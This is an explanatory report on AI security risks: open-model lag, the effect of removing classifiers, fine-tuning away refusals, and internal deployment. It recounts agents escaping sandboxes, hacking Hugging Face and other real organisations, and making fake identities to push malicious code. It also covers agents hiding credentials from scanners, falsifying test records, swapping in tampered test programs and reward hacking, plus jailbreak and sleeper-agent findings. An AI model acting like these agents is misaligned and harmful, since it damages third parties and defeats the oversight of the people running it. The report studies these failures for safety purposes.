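Within months of a theft, anyone may be able to download a model as good as the stolen one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks, AISI put two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. On this view, a stolen copy gives only a brief advantage, and expensive security around the weights only briefly delays others from getting an equally good model.

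This is the best argument against worrying about stolen weights, and its strength depends on how long the lag is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes newer estimates. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated another from a commercial index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

| Date | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Average lag of open-weight models | about 3 | Epoch AI |
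| May 2026 | General capability (ECI) | 4 | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | General capability (Artificial Analysis index), GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 (GLM-5.2), 5 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | AISI |
| July 2026 | Simulated network attack | under 7 (GLM-5.2), over 7 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |
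| October 2026 | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The lag looks longer on cyber tasks than on general benchmarks. AISI has fewer network simulations than short tasks, so it treats the simulations as weaker evidence. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that held for Epoch's figure, four months would become nearly eight. According to the post, however, private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that can degrade their performance.

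These figures also measure only how long ago a closed model first reached the score that an open model has now. A thief would want to know how long open developers will take to match today's best model, which could be much longer after a sudden jump. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The lag is also usually measured from a model's release, but a thief could take the model before then. Even if an open equivalent appeared only four months after release, someone who stole the model at the start of a six-month internal period like GPT-4's would have had it for ten months by then.

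An attacker can do a lot of harm without a lead of many months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. But GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so an attacker could use it without stealing anything, which partly supports the objection. Stolen weights matter most for attacks that the best open model can't yet carry out.

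AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has similar capabilities without the safeguards. Someone who steals a model early gets those capabilities while defenders are still preparing.

A thief can also build on the copy. A state-backed lab could train the stolen model further and use it to generate training data and do AI research, which would give the lab's own next model a better starting point. It's hard to say how much of this advantage would last, since the lab would still need chips and staff, and the closed developers would keep improving their models. But if the thief kept access to the developer's network and copied each new version, the advantage would continue for as long as that access did.

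The release of comparable open models therefore limits how long a single theft matters, but not how much damage the thief can do before then. If the extra harm built up at a steady rate until an open equivalent appeared, a seven-month lag would lead to 75% more of it than a four-month lag. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that is already public. By the same reasoning, an old closed model that a free download can match needs far less protection than a new checkpoint that nobody outside the company has seen.

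## What changes when a model's safeguards are removed?

A thief who runs stolen weights escapes most of a model's safeguards at once. Other people with privileged access usually escape only some of them, and what they can do with the model depends largely on which safeguards remain.

| Safeguard | Access that removes it | What can still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | A helpful-only version; fine-tuning; write access to the weights | Classifiers and account monitoring, as long as the model runs on the developer's servers |
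| Safety instructions in the system prompt | Ordinary API access, for customers who write their own system prompt | Trained refusals, classifiers, monitoring |
| Classifiers | An exemption from the developer; control of the servers; a copy of the weights | Trained refusals; for exempted users, also monitoring |
| Account monitoring and bans | A copy of the weights on other machines; an internal account that nobody logs | Trained refusals; for internal accounts, perhaps classifiers |

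For most kinds of harmful request, switching off the classifiers changes very little. Anthropic tested this on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, by sending both models harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5, without any safeguards outside the weights, gave a harmless response to 97.09% of the requests. Fable 5, with its classifiers on, did so for 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding the claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5's figure to 98.51%, which cut harmful responses by about half.

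Trained refusals therefore provide nearly all the protection against ordinary misuse, and a helpful-only version lacks them in every area. Fable 5's new classifiers cover only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and the development of rival frontier models, so switching them off matters mainly in those areas. A test made up of single requests is a poor guide to long technical projects.

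### Why developers make these versions

When a model refuses a request, a tester can't tell whether it could have done the task. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards can hide the full extent of a model's capabilities, which testers need to know in case someone later steals the weights or finds a jailbreak. Testing the model with and without safeguards also shows how much protection they give.

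Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 for its expert attacks on the model, its trials with human participants and some automated biology tests. Even this version considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. It didn't directly compare the snapshot with the final Mythos 5, but expects the two to have similar dangerous capabilities.

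Helpful-only models are also useful for attacking other models. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7, because a model that refuses harmful requests would be a poor attacker.

Developers also have a commercial and defensive reason to remove safeguards. Fixing a vulnerability often takes the same work as exploiting it, and Fable 5's classifiers block much of that work whatever the user's purpose. Mythos 5 lets Anthropic's partners do it, and Anthropic recommends the older Opus 4.8 to other security professionals. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for its next model.

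### What Fable 5's safeguards withhold from hackers

In Fable 5, a probe (a detector that reads the model's activations) screens all traffic for signs of a cyberattack. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. If a conversation is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead in Anthropic's apps, while API customers get an error unless they have set up a fallback.

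Anthropic published no cyber benchmark scores for Fable 5. The classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's tests that the company considers Fable 5's performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. If that is right, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is roughly what a user gains when the safeguards are removed.

| Task | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known vulnerability from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
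| Find a new vulnerability and gain at least some control over what the program writes to memory (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Progress towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Turn Firefox crashes into working exploits (Firefox 147) | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The gain is small for reproducing known vulnerabilities but very large for writing exploits. Mythos 5 produced working Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage from an attack, so a real attacker would normally need another exploit to take over the computer.

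The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the model had got by then. But Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, which Anthropic switched off for ExploitBench, so a customer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 may get less help than its score suggests. No developer or institute appears to have published a direct comparison of the same model on the same cyber or biology tasks with its classifiers on and then off.

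Anthropic tested its models' safeguards with an automated attacker. It chose short cyber tasks that models like Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked skill. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get the target model to do each task, and could go back or start again whenever it was blocked. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but on only 5% with Fable 5. Mythos 5 without safeguards could presumably do most of the tasks on request.

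Outsiders can sometimes get past the classifiers, but it takes skill and time. Within a few hours, AISI found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get several steps of an attack from the model, but not reliably a whole one. In a public contest on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two successful jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task. The contestants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks as a serious adversary would. A Mythos 5 partner, or someone with a partner's login, doesn't need a jailbreak.

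### What Mythos 5 could give a weapons programme

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic can't say with confidence whether Mythos 5 reaches CB-1, but treats the model as if it does. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

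Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The strongest evidence of such ability came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three teams included a specialist in plant disease and three had only a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to establish much about specialists in general, but the result suggests that the model can also help people who don't already know the field.

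Other tests found serious weaknesses in the model. In a trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, five teams of three people reported that the model gave them moderate to high help with most steps, but experts found critical gaps in every team's plan. Testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and that it carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether any of the model's designs would work.

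Anthropic thinks a highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unsafeguarded biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe such states are currently prioritizing this. Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model. That rating depends partly on the classifiers and the security around the weights, so it doesn't apply to a copy held by someone else.

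### What agents did with their classifiers off

Cyber classifiers can also block attacks that nobody asked the model to carry out. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations, outside the simulation, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

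In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 behaved this way in nine of 43 runs (21%), but that rate is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but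 didn't explain how they could use the internet.

AISI reports no runs with the classifiers on, so its figures can't show how many of the 19 actions the classifiers would have stopped. They might well have stopped all 19, but probably by stopping the whole exercise, since the assigned task was itself a cyberattack. A fair comparison would need a task that the classifiers allow but in which an unsanctioned attack is still a shortcut.

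In the test, alignment training didn't prevent agents from deceiving people online. AISI had not told them to avoid doing so, because such instructions hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with that training. Anthropic says that Fable 5's alignment will be similar to Mythos 5's, because they are the same underlying model. The public is therefore probably using a model with the same tendencies, and relies on the classifiers to catch them.

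AISI next tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in a simulation that touched no live systems. AISI again switched off the model's cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

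These figures indicate that Astra is more prone to such attacks than its two predecessors, at least in this simulation, but they don't measure the effect of removing classifiers from any of the three models. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation.

Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the people most exposed to it are those who run Astra without them. OpenAI's own agents had already escaped from one of the company's cyber evaluations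 in the Hugging Face break-in that July.

A harder AISI test, published in December, shows how much capability safeguards can hold back. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This time AISI disabled internet access.

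A successful run cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who had either model without safeguards could afford that. However, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI also points out that real attackers face the safeguards and monitoring it had removed.

### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

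Someone who can fine-tune a model doesn't need the developer to supply a helpful-only version. Training the model on examples of compliance makes it more likely to comply, even with requests that weren't among the examples. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one graphics processor and less than $200 to reduce the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. The model kept its general abilities.

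A customer of a fine-tuning service can also remove a model's safeguards without having its weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the model's refusals somewhat. A developer that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data and run classifiers on the finished model.

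Fine-tuning can also add dangerous skills, which is harder than removing refusals. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. This is reassuring about gpt-oss but is little evidence about Mythos 5 or Astra, which start with far more skill.

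Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that leading unlearning methods failed within 16 steps of further training. The methods had evidently left the knowledge in the weights and only made it harder to reach.

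Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the beginning works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about these threats, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Someone who stole such a model would not get that knowledge with it.

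Filtering dangerous material out of training data has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which a thief with good sources could provide. They were also much smaller than frontier models. Filtering is probably harder to apply to cybersecurity, because a model that can write and debug complex software already has much of the knowledge needed to attack it. And a developer that wants to sell advanced biology or security skills to vetted customers has to keep that knowledge in the model they use, so it would need to train a separate, filtered model for everyone else.

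### How much does a model help a novice?

Removing safeguards matters less if the model's information doesn't help people do anything dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides the best evidence that it doesn't. It reports a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

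Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a real effect in either direction. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, and even that fell just short of statistical significance. Across the tasks, a model made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

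The trial didn't measure the effect of removing safeguards, because no group used the same models with different safeguards. If the participants' models refused or blocked some biology questions, an unrestricted version might have helped more. If the models answered freely, the small benefit was close to the most that mid-2025 models could offer a beginner. Many novices may lack practical skill, which text can't easily supply.

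The result can also be reconciled with Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5, which concerned well-resourced teams that already include trained scientists. Anthropic's own testers found that the model was more helpful to users with more expertise. A novice with a helpful-only model may still fail at laboratory work, but a state programme with stolen weights has people who can do that work, and it would be using a model about a year newer than the ones in the trial.

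## What are the risks of unreleased models used inside the company?

Developers use their newest models before anyone else can, often for months. GPT-4 was used internally for about six months before release, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reports at least six weeks of internal use for Claude Mythos Preview. Some models are never released. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expect this to become more common, because a company whose model speeds up its own research has good reason not to sell it to competitors.

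An internal model may be more capable than any model available to customers, and its developer may not have finished testing it. It often has fewer restrictions. OpenAI provides its models to customers with a system prompt, classifiers and an automatic reviewer that checks agents' actions, but it used none of these in the cyber tests that went wrong in July 2026. An internal model may also have credentials that no customer's model has, giving it access to the developer's code, its computing clusters and the systems that train its next models.

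An unreleased model used inside the company could cause serious harm in three ways. A person could direct it to do harm, it could take actions that go beyond what anyone intended, or its work could corrupt later models and the tests meant to catch their faults.

Public evidence about internal models does not yet show deliberate misuse by staff, so the concern rests on what their access would allow. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a hypothetical insider who gets a well-behaved model to hand its weights to a foreign government. The companies' 2026 disclosures include no such case. Outsiders can also gain access through an insider's carelessness. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

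In several documented cases, models have gone beyond what anybody intended. These cases also provide some early evidence about effects on later models and tests.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that only a few staff used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part. OpenAI ran both models without classifiers to measure the most they could do, and its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests.

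Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. The agent could download software from an internal store, using a login that many agents shared. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in that store, and they found weaknesses in it that let them reach the internet. By the end of June they had made themselves its administrators. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about after the store crashed on 4 July, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online.

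Two employees of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

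Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They went to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents obtained the flags, so the attack did not help them.

The agents got in by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's platform and using login details that its users had left in public view. OpenAI reports in its technical account that the agents downloaded four private code repositories, took some internal data, and gained administrator control of at least one server cluster. On 19 July, agents also took over an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

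OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents sending messages through the store, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI then shut down the test, stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and moved the model's weights to restricted storage. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

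The message board made the agents far more dangerous than the same number working alone. If an isolated agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of finding a way out of its sandbox, the chance that at least one of 1,000 such agents escapes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and on average one does. If the agents can share what they find, the chance of a first escape is the same, but all the others can then follow. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Of the 533 active on the board once the attack had picked up, over 90% joined in. Some refused, and wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

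Wijk and colleagues focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their findings, though they say they flagged every important redaction. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone, although a company has little reason to invent such failures.

### The model that posted to GitHub

On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed problems with another unreleased model, designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff had limited, monitored access to it. They had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

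The model followed the contest's instructions. When the sandbox blocked outside access, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. In another task, it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions and disguised a login token to get it past a security scanner.

The harm from the GitHub post was slight. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, so an idea from an internal OpenAI model had reached a competitor's work.

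OpenAI paused staff access to the model, though no law required it to. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI sees the episode as evidence for starting with a small, monitored group of users, and it did catch the problem before any wider release. Transformer estimates that OpenAI disclosed the episode publicly at least ten weeks after the post, and two months after it had celebrated the same model's mathematical work without mentioning its behaviour.

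### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

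In each test, the model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a flag. The model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, the models did have internet access. They ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring, but still had their refusal training. They had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data.

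| Model | Release status | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early checkpoint of a released model | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Released | In four runs, attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its production data | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
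| Claude Mythos 5 | Trusted partners only | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Research model | No release planned | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

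Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of the intrusions, and told the affected organisations four days later. The two it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic has since added monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen, set requirements for outside test providers, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

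### Why credentials matter so much

Both companies gave their agents little access in the cyber tests. OpenAI's agents had a login for downloading software, and Anthropic's had an internet connection by mistake. The agents did most of the damage with credentials they found during the tests. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset, and other agents used these to reach servers that held more powerful credentials. Mythos 5 got into the security company's database in a similar way.

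A list of an agent's granted permissions can therefore badly understate what it can reach. To estimate that, the company would also have to count every credential the agent could find and everything each one gives access to. Few security teams could do this confidently for the whole internet, so cutting the agent's internet connection is safer.

The problem is harder for agents that do useful internal work, because they need real permissions. An agent often works under an employee's account, which probably allows much more than any one task requires. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it replayed some of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards on. In one case, the model noticed that a resource was missing and, without good reason, logged into other machines under its user's account. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to enter colleagues'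 machines. In another case, it ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine, but the command timed out. The new safeguards missed both cases, which OpenAI rated low in severity.

### Effects on later models and on tests

Developers already depend on their models to build the next ones. Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, and the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer. A flaw in a model that does this work could spread to its successors, and some events at OpenAI show how.

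One cause is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training by completing a task in a way its developers didn't intend. During a training run that contributed to the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code. This behaviour went unnoticed and the training reinforced it, which OpenAI thinks may have made the finished model more inclined to cheat in the cyber tests. The agents weren't trying to shape a later model.

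Agents can also affect other models through what they leave behind. On 19 July, a different unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in OpenAI's systems and used them to regain administrator control of the software store. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. That account is second-hand, and it's unclear whether any later model read the notes.

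Some agents tampered with their own tests. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI found that agents had replaced a trusted test program in its store with a version they controlled, though it has no evidence that any other test ran it. If the agents had gone further, OpenAI could have been judging its models on false results. The investigators could tell from the agents' written reasoning, which the agents had left unaltered, that they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

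None of these cases involved a model that secretly set out to corrupt its successor, which is still a mostly theoretical possibility. Stix and colleagues worry about "scheming" systems, which pursue their own goals while hiding them from their developers. A scheming system used for AI research inside a company could gain resources and influence over later models without anyone noticing. They also describe a scenario in which AI research speeds up so much out of public view that one company gains enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

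The argument depends on whether training would produce a model with hidden goals, and whether its developer would catch it. There is some reason to worry about detection. Sabotage is easy to hide in research, because nobody knows the right answer in advance and a slightly wrong result looks like an ordinary mistake. Delaney and Acharya point to a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under particular conditions. The researchers had put the bad behaviour into those models on purpose, however, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its own four incidents. Those incidents are much better evidence that models will cheat to finish a task than that they have long-term plans.

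### Were these only faults of test set-up?

Companies still have good reason to test unreleased models. They can't tell what safeguards a model needs until they know what it can do, and finding that out after release would be worse. Most tests also do no harm. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006. The models also weren't trying to cause damage for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

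The low rate is limited reassurance, because a failure can be very rare across all tests but common when the conditions for it are in place. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and doesn't say in how many of them it was actually online with a real target within reach. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The simulation may exaggerate the danger, since the newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

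In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had been misled about where they were. It later withdrew much of that. It reran Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unmistakable. The research model may have stopped only by chance, because it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic still believes, very likely correctly, that none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

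OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to close the connection, but its agents got out through flaws that nobody at the company knew about. Better isolation would have helped, but as models get better at finding such flaws, developers can be less sure that their isolation works.

Another problem with the objection is that test set-up and access largely overlap. The set-up determines what the model can connect to, which logins it has, which safeguards are on and who is watching. A misconfigured network gives a model access that nobody meant to grant. So it makes little sense to blame the set-up rather than the access.

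Whether a model had been released mattered less. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7, which customers could use with safeguards, both attacked real systems. Those safeguards appear to work well. OpenAI found that its production system prompt and the software around the model could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer in ExploitGym. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. It is less certain that monitoring works. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

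All the serious harm came from tests in which the company had told a model to hack something, so these cases are weaker evidence of how an internal agent would behave when writing code or running experiments. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The GitHub incident is some evidence against that, because OpenAI had given the model an ordinary research task and it still broke out of its sandbox.

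## Which people could abuse privileged access?

The agents in those incidents were mostly trying to finish tasks their developers had set. A person with similar access might intend harm or just want to sell what they can see. Few cases are public, so the aims and warning signs in this table are partly inference.

| Group | Access they may hold | Plausible aims | What could reveal misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
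| Employees acting alone | Internal models, code and documents; for a few, the weights | Money, a new job or company, revenge | Large transfers to personal accounts; opening files unrelated to their work |
| Employees recruited or coerced by a state or rival | The same | Whatever the recruiter wants, including sabotage | Undisclosed outside contacts, payments or travel; searches about executives and meetings |
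| Contractors and vendors | Test versions, training data, accounts on a client's behalf | Curiosity, resale, helping another client | Prompts that have nothing to do with the contract; logins from unfamiliar places |
| Outsiders with stolen credentials | Whatever the account's owner can open | Espionage, extortion, publicity | New devices; behaviour that doesn't fit the owner |
| Company leaders | Potentially everything, including the power to change the rules | Commercial advantage, political power | Missing logs; unexplained use of computing power; reports from staff |

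### Employees acting alone

An employee can take many confidential files without breaking into any system. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to a US Justice Department statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. The trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and did not include any model's weights.

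Ding was meanwhile building a business in China. In November 2023 he circulated a document proposing to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors also alleged that he had an intern use his Google badge while Ding was in China, to make it appear that he was in the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day for the trade-secret thefts, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei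 Ding?* reports.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, puts the number of sanctioned entities at five. Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction. The courts have so far found that Ding stole from Google but have not upheld the claim that he spied for China, although some later news reports still describe the theft as spying.

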